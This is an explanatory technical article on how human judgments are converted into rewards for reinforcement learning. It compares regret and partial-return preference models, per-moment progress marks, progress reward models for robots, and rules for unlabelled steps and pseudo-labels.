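| | Ends 2 steps away | Ends 6 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| V* at the end | −2 | −6 |
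| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return rule predicts a 50% chance of choosing either clip. The regret rule predicts a 98% chance of choosing the clip that gets closer to the goal. In this task, any two clips of equal length have the same partial return unless one reaches the goal, so someone who judged by partial return couldn't say which direction was better.

In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a similar crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost reward so far, so the first clip has the higher partial return.

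The two rules agree when both clips start from the same state and run to the end of the episode, and nothing depends on chance. V* at the start is then the same for both clips and V* at the end is zero, so the difference in regret comes only from the difference in partial return. In simulations, the rules also performed about equally well on clips of 20 steps, though regret usually did better on shorter ones.

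When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the expected return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. This measure depends on the quality of the decision, not on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, while the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe option is better. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from her choices whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it lost, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

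Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons covering every pair of clips, choices based on regret always identify a reward with the correct set of optimal policies, even if people never make mistakes. The clips ranked highest are exactly those with zero regret, and they show which actions are best in each state. It is less clear that people would rank a losing gamble above a safe choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked.

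The regret rule also takes a lot of computation. V* depends on the reward that the system is still learning, so in principle the task has to be solved again each time the reward changes. The experiments used an approximation of V* based on a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six adjustable weights.

### How well each rule predicted people's choices

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to compare the rules on human data. A van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road, 2 for each move on brick and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as sums of money and practised driving before they compared pairs of three-step clips. Of 143 workers, the researchers excluded 58 because of their answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring a clip in which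 the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices.

The researchers gave each rule the true reward, adjusting only its scale, and measured how well the rule predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. The last column below converts the average loss into the typical probability the rule assigned to the choice a person made.

| Rule | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
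| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Partial return, V* at start and V* at end, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, but neither predicted them well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagreed, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary clips. The fitted weights in the last row suggest that regret counts the starting state too heavily. If partial return has a weight of 1, the value of the end state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state has a weight of −0.53, whereas regret assumes 1 and −1. People seem to have taken nearly full account of how good the van's final position was, but only about half account of how good its starting position was.

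The researchers then learned rewards from the choices and calculated the best policy for each reward. On their scale, a policy that moves at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. With all 1,812 choices, both rules led to policies that scored above 0.9. When the researchers split the choices into smaller training sets, the regret rule reached that level more often than the total-reward rule.

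The difference was much larger on the first 1,437 choices collected. Regret scored 0.999, while partial return scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. In each of these pairs, both clips contained the same number of moves before any ending, so the choices couldn't determine the constant added to each move's reward. If that constant makes the reward for driving positive, the van can collect more reward by never arriving. The researchers collected the later choices specifically to help the partial-return rule, and included clips that ended early, with zero reward for the missing steps. Removing only those clips from the full dataset lowered partial return's score to −12.7 again.

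So the undetermined constant caused the most dramatic failure, and choosing the clips differently was enough to prevent it. The regret rule didn't need this change, because adding a constant to every reward can change which actions are best, and therefore the regrets.

The researchers also ran simulations on 100 random versions of the game, using generated choices instead of human ones. They first used each rule to learn from choices generated by that same rule. With 30 choices, regret led to near-best behaviour in 83 of the games and partial return in 73. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91. They also tried each rule on choices generated by the other. Learning with the partial-return rule from regret-based choices worked better than the reverse, so partial return, the usual rule, tolerates this mismatch fairly well.

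### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation for that tolerance. Both rules predict choices from the difference between two sums over steps. Partial return sums the rewards, while regret uses each step's advantage relative to the best policy, A*(s, a), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If people judge by regret and an engineer fits the usual partial-return model, the fitted numbers are estimates of A*, but the engineer then trains an agent on them as though they were rewards.

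In the task where every step costs 1 point, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because it costs a point and leaves the agent one step further back. Without chance or discounting,

A*(s, a) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The exact advantage is the original reward plus a shaping term whose potential is V*. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, using it as the reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. It may also make learning easier, because the original reward is −1 for every move, while the advantage is immediately higher for a good move than for a bad one.

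The mistake becomes harmful when the constant is wrong. In this task, a step away from the goal and a step back have a total advantage of −2. If the fitted numbers are all too high by more than 1, that loop has a positive total, and an undiscounted agent can get more reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Rescaling to a mean of zero doesn't reliably prevent this. If the agent steps away from the goal as often as towards it, the mean advantage is −1, so rescaling adds 1 to every step and the loop's total becomes zero. A small further error could make it positive. Making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, prevents the agent from gaining by delaying the end.

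Advantages also become outdated when the environment changes. In a grid like Knox and Stone's, where a route becomes blocked, the step that used to be best keeps its advantage of 0, while a reward of −1 per move would still be correct.

An engineer who knows that the numbers are advantages can avoid the problem with the constant by having the agent take the action with the highest number in each state, as TAMER does.

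The distinction matters less for most language models, because developers usually treat a whole response as a single action. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between the rules, and that the standard training method can be derived from either one. They prefer the derivation from regret because the derivation from partial return must set the discount factor to 0 without a good reason. The difference could matter again if developers ask people to compare long conversations or sequences of actions.

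### Getting people to compare in the way the rule assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people compare clips, rather than change the rule to fit people. They kept the delivery game and taught everyone the same rewards, then randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group steered towards partial return or regret. They tried three methods of steering.

The first method displayed each clip's partial return or regret. This requires the true reward, which isn't available in practice, but it tests whether people can be influenced at all. The second method taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"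 In a further test of the second method, people trained on the delivery game and then compared clips from a spaceship game.

| Method | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 39–43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) | better for both |
| Training, same game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) | worse for partial return, better for regret |
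| Training, different game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no | better for both |
| Different question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | small, not significant | better for both |

The last column is based on curves showing how often the learned rewards led to near-best behaviour at different training set sizes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared these curves by eye, without a significance test, and most of the groups were small.

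In one case in the second row, people followed the partial-return rule more closely but the agent still did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward under that rule. People who judge strictly by partial return have no preference between clips with equal total reward, even if one is heading towards the goal and the other away from it, so their choices may leave out information that the agent needs.

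Training people to judge by regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. People trained this way reported more trouble concentrating and following the instructions than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because even without any steering, people's choices fitted regret better than the choices of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

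A final experiment with 10 people per group added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The question about decision-making didn't significantly shift people towards regret. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge outcomes, including luck. It didn't significantly shift them towards that standard, but it did shift them towards regret (p < 0.05). Wording can affect what people compare, but its effect is hard to predict, so an engineer would need to test a new question before relying on it.

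### Giving some moments more weight

Partial return and regret both add up a clip's steps with equal weight. People may instead remember one striking moment, such as a robot falling over. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore let the model learn how much each step counts:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(Σ wₜr̂ₜ over clip 1 − Σ wₜr̂ₜ over clip 2)

The reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step t. The weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, including later steps, and the weights in each clip add up to 1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, produces both numbers. It trains on people's choices with the usual loss, so nobody has to mark the important moments.

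Kim and colleagues tested the model on recorded behaviour, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task that they made themselves. They compared it with two models that weighted every step equally. One scored each step separately, and the other used a different kind of network to account for earlier steps. They then trained agents on each model's rewards and, for reference, on the true task reward. The table gives average scores over four tasks of each kind.

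| Tasks | True reward | Separate steps | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The largest gain was in the mazes, where the learned weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. But the Preference Transformer also differs from the history model in its network, so these scores don't show how much the unequal weighting contributed. History mattered in another test, where Kim and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward has to depend on the number of rotations so far, and an agent trained on separately scored steps failed to learn the trick.

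In another test, a program that added up the true rewards in each clip replaced the human judge. The two equal-weight models did much better on some of the easier tasks with the program's choices than with human ones. The program and the human judges often disagreed, partly because people noticed which way the maze robot was heading, which the program didn't take into account. So a conversion rule can look adequate in simulation because the simulated judge follows the same rule.

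The learned weights help to explain people's choices, but Kim and colleagues don't use them to train the agent. The agent receives only r̂ₜ at each step, and its return is the usual sum of these rewards. Suppose a clip has nine steps worth +1 and a fall worth −5, and the model gives the fall half of the total weight. The weighted sum is −2, which explains why people reject the clip, but the agent's undiscounted return is +4. For future work, Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in the agent's training.

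## Marks of progress and error turned into a reward at every moment

Two clips are easy to compare when they show the same task from a similar start, but much harder when every recording has a different room, conversation and instructions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind faced this problem, so they asked people to mark moments of progress or error within a single recording. Their conversion rule turns each mark into comparisons between the moments before it and the moments after it.

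### Five million marks on a simulated house

The agent controlled a figure in a simulated 3D house. In each five-minute episode, a person gave the agent instructions or asked it questions. It had first learned by behavioural cloning, which means copying the recorded actions of people playing the same role.

Raters then watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on moments of progress or error. In some recordings, a person played the agent's role. In others, the agent acted and a second person took over whenever it failed, so the data included mistakes followed by corrections. The raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

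Raters were told to give a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck each deserved a positive mark. Picking up something else or entering the wrong room deserved a negative one. Raters could move back and forth through the recording, so the timing of a mark didn't depend on how quickly they reacted, as it does with a TAMER trainer's button press.

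### From marks to a utility curve

The method, called the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, trains a neural network to give each moment a number U, its utility, based on everything the agent has seen and heard so far. For every pair of moments in an episode, the loss compares the earlier moment's utility, u₁, with the later one's, u₂, in a way that depends on the marks between them.

| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the utilities |
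|---|---|---|
| Positive only | −log logistic(u₂ − u₁) | raises the later one above the earlier |
| Negative only | −log logistic(u₁ − u₂) | lowers the later one below the earlier |
| None | C × (u₂ − u₁)² | pulls the two together |
| Both kinds | none | none |

The first two rows are the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but they compare two moments of one recording instead of two clips. The method ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, because the marks don't show whether the agent ended up better or worse off. C sets how strongly pairs with no marks between them count, and the paper doesn't report its value.

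Take an episode of eight steps with a positive mark at step 2 and a negative mark at step 5. It has nine moments, numbered from 0 before the first step to 8 after the last, and the marks divide them into three groups: 0–1, 2–4 and 5–8. Of the 36 pairs, 6 have only the positive mark between them, 12 have only the negative mark, 10 have no mark and 8 have both. The fitted utility should therefore be roughly flat at first, jump up at step 2, stay flat, and drop at step 5. (Abramson and colleagues give no worked example, so the arithmetic for this episode, here and below, is not theirs.)

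The 8 ignored pairs are the only ones that would compare the start of the episode directly with its end. Whether the agent finishes above or below where it started depends on the sizes of the jump and the drop, which no rater specified. As with perfectly consistent choices between clips, this episode alone can't determine the scale, so the sizes depend on the rest of the data and on what the network can fit.

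The negative mark also enters twice as many comparisons as the positive one because it has more unmarked moments around it, not because it is more important.

Without the penalty on unmarked pairs, nothing would stop the utility from drifting upwards between marks, and the agent would receive that drift as reward. The penalty treats an unmarked pair as one where nothing changed. This is right when the agent is standing still, but wrong when it is steadily carrying the duck towards the correct shelf while the rater waits for it to arrive.

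The researchers also created artificial mistakes. In about a third of episodes, they replaced the instruction with one from another episode, or the agent's spoken reply with an unrelated one. The fitted rewards were graded, although the marks have only two values. In one example, wrong answers to a question earned negative rewards, but plausible ones were penalized less than incoherent ones.

### Paying the agent for changes in utility

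The reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the episode up to moment t. Without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, as potentials do in shaping, so the total reward is the final utility minus the initial utility. An engineer could instead turn the marks into rewards more directly, and the choice of method affects the total. The table shows the rewards for the eight-step episode under two simple rules.

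| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use each mark once | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry each mark forward to the next | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the second rule, each mark stands until the rater gives another, so the total depends on how long each mark lasts. If the agent had made its mistake at step 7 instead of step 5, the same two marks would have given a total of +3. The change in utility gives the same rewards as the first rule if the jump and the drop are both exactly one unit, which the training doesn't guarantee.

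Abramson and colleagues wanted the agent to maximise the change in utility over the whole episode, but they trained it with a discount factor of 0.96. An agent that gains one unit of utility and loses it again on the next step therefore receives

1 − 0.96 = +0.04

although it is back where it started. The longer it delays the loss, the more it keeps. After 17 steps a loss counts for only half, so the same gain and loss are worth about +0.5.

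With the shaping formula of Ng, Harada and Russell, γU(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ), the gain would be worth 0.96 and the loss one step later would be worth −0.96 after discounting. The plain difference equals this shaping term plus (1 − γ)U(xₜ₊₁), so in effect it adds a reward of 4% of the agent's current utility at every step.

That extra reward was useful here because the agent had no other reward, and shaping terms alone would have ranked every policy equally. It also doesn't make it worthwhile for the agent to keep undoing progress, since gaining and losing one unit on alternate steps forever is worth about 0.51, while gaining it once and keeping it is worth 1.

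The cancellation relies on raters noticing losses. If they mark every time the agent picks up the duck but never when it puts the duck down in the wrong place, the model can learn a utility that rises with each pickup. This is possible because the utility depends on the whole history of the episode as well as on where the duck is now.

### Paying the agent the marks themselves

The researchers also tried a reward model that predicts the marks. At each step it estimates the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, then draws one of the three according to those probabilities. The agent receives +1, −1 or 0 accordingly.

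The researchers trained agents on both kinds of reward while continuing to train them to imitate people. To supply instructions, they replayed what people had said in recorded episodes and let the agent act freely. The person in the recording couldn't respond to what the agent did, so the agent had little chance to learn from a real exchange.

The agent trained on utility changes succeeded in 89% of live interactions, as judged by the people giving the instructions. That was 93% of the success rate of people in the same role, and significantly better than imitation alone. On an automatic test that asked the agent to place one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. On a set of 162 difficult scenarios taken from real interactions, it also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. The improvement was larger for moving and handling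 objects than for answering questions.

The agent trained on predicted marks also did better than imitation alone, but significantly worse than the one trained on utility changes. The researchers called these experiments preliminary, and they don't isolate the effect of the conversion rule, because the two reward models differed in other ways. Both had the same starting point, extra training tasks and artificial mistakes, and most of the same network, but the mark predictor had a different output network with its own memory. It received the rater's actual earlier marks as input during training but its own earlier guesses in use, so one wrong guess could lead to more.

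The model's rewards were also noisier. If it predicted a 30% chance of a positive mark, the same behaviour would sometimes earn +1 and sometimes 0. Using the average of 0.3 as the reward would have removed that noise without changing the model. The agent would also have rarely received a reward, because at about 14 marks in five minutes, nearly every step has no mark. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

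### Equal marks and short-sighted agents

Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every mark as equally important. A rater can't show that finishing the task matters more than picking up the duck, or that one mistake is worse than another.

They also warn that turning these marks into a reward at every moment may produce short-sighted agents. People find it easier to judge what has just happened than its long-term consequences. An agent may therefore avoid an action that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, the agent might have to move a box that nobody mentioned to get to the shelf, and a rater could reasonably mark that move as irrelevant.

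Discounting can make an agent short-sighted even if the utilities are right. Suppose moving the box lowers utility by one unit and allows a gain of 1.5 units 17 steps later. The total change is +0.5, but at a discount factor of 0.96 the plan is worth about −0.25, so the agent would leave the box where it is.

The reward model is also useful only for judging behaviour similar to what raters have seen. The researchers tested a remedy on one task, building towers. They trained an agent, collected and marked 66,000 episodes of its behaviour, updated the reward model and trained a new agent. The new agent scored better than both the first agent and people on the same task.

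### What later progress rewards changed

Robotics researchers have since developed many reward models of this kind, which *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys. Several recent models still use a progress curve but make different assumptions about unmarked time and the size of a setback.

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people label stretches of video as progressing, regressing or stagnant, so people mark a lack of progress explicitly. A reward model learns to predict these labels as +1, −1 and 0. The system adds up the predictions to get a progress curve, which it fixes at 1 where the task is complete. It then uses the curve to weight each recorded action when a robot learns by imitation.

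On a task that involved folding a towel and putting it in a box, plain imitation succeeded 62.1% of the time. An earlier progress model that relied on dividing the task into stages reached 78.5%. Mao and colleagues' reward model reached 92.3% with the earlier method's weighting rule and 99.4% with their own. The comparison between these last two results is the most informative about conversion, because only the rule that turned progress into weights changed.

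The rule multiplies each gain in progress by the ratio of the episode's length to the average episode length. Without this scaling, actions from short episodes would count for more, because progress has to rise from 0 to 1 in fewer steps. After scaling, an average gain gets a weight of 0.5, and a gain at least two standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0, so the robot doesn't imitate that action.

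Adding up labels can still misjudge how much work a mistake undoes. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, illustrate this with a robot that drops a screw while assembling a model aeroplane. If each moment of regression subtracts only a little, the running total may stay close to its old level, although the whole attempt to insert the screw has failed. If the regression lasts long enough, the total may fall far enough to remove credit for parts the robot has already fitted as well.

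They therefore ask annotators to mark where each subtask ends and any poor or failed stretches within it. A failure resets progress on the current subtask to zero but doesn't change progress on completed ones. In their example, the robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is about 88% of the way through inserting the screw when it drops it. Overall progress falls from 0.76 to 0.67. It stays there for 19 seconds while the robot picks up the drill and puts it back, then rises to 0.78 once the screw is in.

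Cao and colleagues count unmarked time as normal progress, unlike the DeepMind study, so their curve rises 20 times as fast during unmarked time as during a stretch marked as poor. A rater who overlooks a fumble therefore gives the robot credit for it. In the DeepMind study, overlooking an advance denies the agent credit.

To test these targets, they trained an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on its original targets and on their own, then checked how often each version scored a well-executed moment above a badly executed moment of the same subtask. The new targets raised this rate from 63.9% to 83.8% for the aeroplane and from 76.0% to 87.0% for a toy car. Both versions used the same network, so this is fairly direct evidence that the way annotations become targets affects the fitted reward, although the test used only 12 badly executed moments per task.

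For reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues use plain differences in progress, as the DeepMind study did, but with a discount factor of 0.997. An agent that gains one unit of progress and loses it on the next step then nets a reward of only 0.003.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a form of shaping designed to leave the best policy unchanged, so that intermediate rewards don't draw the agent away from the task. They also keep predicted progress between 0 and 1 by measuring each advance as a share of the distance remaining and each setback as a share of the distance covered. If progress is 0.6, an advance of one half raises it to 0.8 and a setback of one half lowers it to 0.3. They add pairs of moments with nearly equal progress, labeled as zero, to teach the model to recognize when nothing has changed.

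Of these methods, Nie, Fan and colleagues' *Event2Reward* (2026) is the closest to the DeepMind one, as it also learns from comparisons between moments of the same recording. Annotators identify stalls, setbacks and recoveries. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model must score the moments after the drop at least a set margin below both the moment before it and the recovery. In successful recordings without such events, progress rises with time from 0 to 1.

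Nie and colleagues tested what each kind of training signal contributed. They started every version from the same reward model, which had been trained with time labels, and then trained each version further in a different way. The table shows how often the rewards satisfied the comparisons for setbacks without recovery, and the average gap between the highest and lowest score in a recording.

| Continued training | Comparisons satisfied | Average range of scores |
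|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Comparisons only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

With comparisons alone, the model ordered moments best but gave them all nearly the same score, so the agent received almost no reward for progress. Using comparisons and time labels together led to the best policies on all four simulated tasks. Average success over training was 36.7%, compared with 19.6% for time labels alone. Replacing the comparisons between moments with preferences between whole recordings lowered it to 19.4%.

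Nie and colleagues add a discounted shaping term to the reward for completing the task, so progress that is later lost adds nothing to the total reward. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, their method's success rate averaged 60.0% across three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for RoboMeter and 23.3% for the completion reward alone.

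## Rewards assumed for steps that nobody labelled

A robot can record thousands of episodes in the time a person needs to label a few dozen, so most recorded behaviour has no label. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) had about 4,000 episodes per task for learning a reward, but only 16 to 47 of them had step labels.

An engineer can give unlabelled steps a constant reward, let a model guess the missing labels, or leave the steps out. TAMER and COACH leave them out, so the trainer's silence changes nothing, while the DeepMind study's penalty on unmarked pairs assumes that nothing happened between the two steps in a pair. If an engineer leaves steps out when training the reward model but later trains the agent on them, the model still gives each one a reward that nobody has checked against a label.

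### Counting unlabelled steps as failures

Konyushkova and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, including putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. The agents learned offline, which means from recorded behaviour alone. A step's label r was 1 if the task was solved at that moment and 0 otherwise, and the labels came from the simulator, not from people. The reward model R(s) predicts a number between 0 and 1, and its loss has two parts:

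loss = average over labelled steps of [−r log R(s) − (1 − r) log(1 − R(s))] + average over unlabelled steps of [−log(1 − R(s))]

The first part is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. The second treats every unlabelled step as a failure, although some of the unlabelled episodes succeeded.

These wrong zeros needn't ruin the reward. Suppose a certain kind of success makes up 4% of the labelled steps and 1% of the unlabelled ones. The loss is lowest when R = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the wrong zeros lower the reward for success from 1 to 0.8, but success still ranks above failure, which gets 0. However, if a kind of success appears only in unlabelled episodes, perhaps because the arm solved the task in a way that no labelled episode shows, nothing in the loss keeps its reward above 0.

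This data also contained few wrong zeros. Episodes ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps if it didn't, so even a successful episode contained only about 20 steps whose reward should have been 1.

Agents whose reward model was trained only on the labelled steps sometimes did worse than plain imitation. Training the reward model on the unlabelled steps too, with an assumed reward of zero, brought agents close to the performance of those trained on the true reward. With eight times as many labels, the labelled-only version improved but seldom matched the version with zeros, which worked about equally well with few labels or many. A likely reason is that the labelled episodes were all successful, so a model trained on them alone had few examples of failure.

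Konyushkova and colleagues also found that the damage from an imperfect reward depends on the learning algorithm. CRR, an algorithm that imitates recorded actions and uses rewards only to weight them, did nearly as well with a learned reward as with the true one. Another algorithm, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with the learned one.

### Why a wrong zero can do little harm

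In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible reward on their scale, and did not train a reward model.

Take an action with true reward r, and suppose that a fraction f of its appearances in the data have labels. The agent then sees an average reward of f × r. If the labelled steps are a random 1% of the data, f is 0.01 everywhere. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, and the ranking of policies stays the same. (Offline algorithms usually also penalise the agent for departing from the recorded behaviour. That penalty doesn't shrink, so the agent stays closer to what it has seen.)

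The ranking of actions can change when f, the fraction of the time an action is labelled, varies between actions. An action worth 0.4 that is always labelled keeps its average reward of 0.4, while an action worth 0.9 that is labelled a tenth of the time drops to 0.09.

Along with this bias, the agent gets far more evidence about where each action leads, so it can learn from unlabelled steps how to reach a place that labelled steps have shown to be valuable. Yu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the benefit of the extra data most outweighs the bias in long tasks, because the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's effective length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to it.

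They tested the rule on a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The data came from expert, medium or random policies. The table shows the trained agents' scores for four of the seven combinations tested.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros for the rest | True rewards for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
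| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

The agent scored lower with zeros in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score just as much when the rewards were correct, so the zeros didn't cause that drop. When the labelled data was medium and the rest random, the extra steps raised the score with true rewards and lowered it with zeros, so the conversion rule was the cause.

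In the last row, the agent scored highly even though nearly all the expert steps were wrongly given a reward of zero. The score is probably due more to imitation than to the reward, because the algorithm keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, most of which was expert.

Yu and colleagues reduced the harm by keeping an unlabelled step only if the agent's current value estimate for it was high compared with those for the labelled data. This raised the score from 64.8 to 78.1 in the second row and from 9.9 to 33.2 in the third.

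Yu and colleagues also compared setting the missing rewards to zero with using a model to predict them. In a maze task, agents scored 82.7 with zeros, 17.2 with the labelled data alone and 0 with predicted rewards. They suggest that zeros worked better than predictions because a zero can only be too low, while a prediction can also be too high, and an agent that maximises reward seeks out those overestimates.

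Guessing the missing rewards isn't always worse than setting them to zero, however. On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, zeros led to an average success rate of 56.4% and guesses to 41.0%, but for closing a door, zeros led to 12.3% and guesses to 99.3%. Zeros did well on average even though, by Yu and colleagues' count, about 60% of the unlabelled data showed the task being done successfully.

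### When zero becomes praise

All of this depends on zero being the lowest reward. The table below shows the labels for one good step and one poor step on three scales.

| Scale | Good step | Poor step | An unlabelled step given 0 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | worse than both |
| −1 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | better than the poor step, worse than the good one |
| −1 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | better than both |

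Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero is pessimistic when labels run from 0 to 1 and optimistic when they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, an agent gains by doing things that nobody has judged, because unlabelled steps get the highest possible reward. An engineer can create this incentive by accident, for example by asking people to mark only mistakes. The order of operations also matters, because filling the gaps with zeros after shifting the labels to average zero makes every unlabelled step count as average.

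The safer form of the rule is to use the lowest value on the labels' scale. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to data they expect to be bad. They record 50,000 steps of an agent acting at random, give every step the lowest reward the task allows, and train a reward model to predict that reward. They also train the agent briefly on this data so that its behavior has changed before a person starts giving feedback. The person's ratings or comparisons then train the reward model further.

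Muslimani and Taylor added this step to four existing methods for learning from comparisons and tested each on nine robot tasks with simulated teachers. It significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and made no significant difference in the other 13. They report that it also worked in a study with 16 human teachers. Copying Yu and colleagues' rule directly didn't work in this setting. That version put the zero-reward steps into the agent's training data without pre-training the reward model.

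The method assumes that every step in the bad data has a true reward close to the minimum. Nobody can check this without the true reward, so Muslimani and Taylor choose data they expect to meet the assumption. Random movement usually meets it on a hard task, but a robot arm moving randomly might knock a door shut when the task is to close it. Recordings of a half-trained agent are riskier. If a robot carries a cup correctly for 90 steps and drops it in the last 10, the method gives all 100 steps the lowest reward.

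Later feedback can correct such an error, but the method makes this less likely because it leaves the original bad data out of its queries to save the teacher's time. Good steps in that data keep their low reward unless the agent does something similar and the teacher happens to see it.

### Letting the reward model answer for people

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) use the reward model to label comparisons that nobody has judged, and call these labels pseudo-labels.

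1. Train a reward model on the comparisons that a teacher has judged, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Draw pairs of clips from the agent's unlabelled recordings and compute the probability that each clip is the better one.
3. If the probability for one clip exceeds a threshold, record it as the winner. Otherwise, leave the pair out.
4. Train the model on the teacher's answers and its own together, then repeat with new pairs.

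Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.99 means that one clip's total reward is at least 4.6 points higher than the other's. On a walking task, thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 worked about equally well, but 0.95 was worse.

Pseudo-labels alone teach the model little, because it already assigns those answers a high probability. A comparison pushes two scores apart with a force of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded answer, so a pseudo-label accepted at 0.99 pushes with a force of only 0.01. Park and colleagues increase this force by cropping the clips. They take a random stretch of each clip and keep the original answer, assuming that a person would still prefer the same one. If the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.99 for the full clips but only 0.8 for the cropped ones, the force is 0.2,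 or twenty times as strong.

The two cropped clips in a pair have the same length because the model compares their total rewards. Cropping can still make a label wrong. If someone rejected a clip because the robot fell over in the last half second, a crop that leaves out the fall is still labelled as rejected.

In simulation, SURF needed much less feedback than the method it builds on. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while the earlier method needed 2,500. In the walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and combining them worked best.

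The teacher in these experiments was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Such consistent answers can justify predicted probabilities of 99%. People are less consistent, and a model that accounts for this may never reach the threshold. For example, Christiano and colleagues assume that some answers are random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%, so a threshold of 0.99 applied to those probabilities would reject every pseudo-label.

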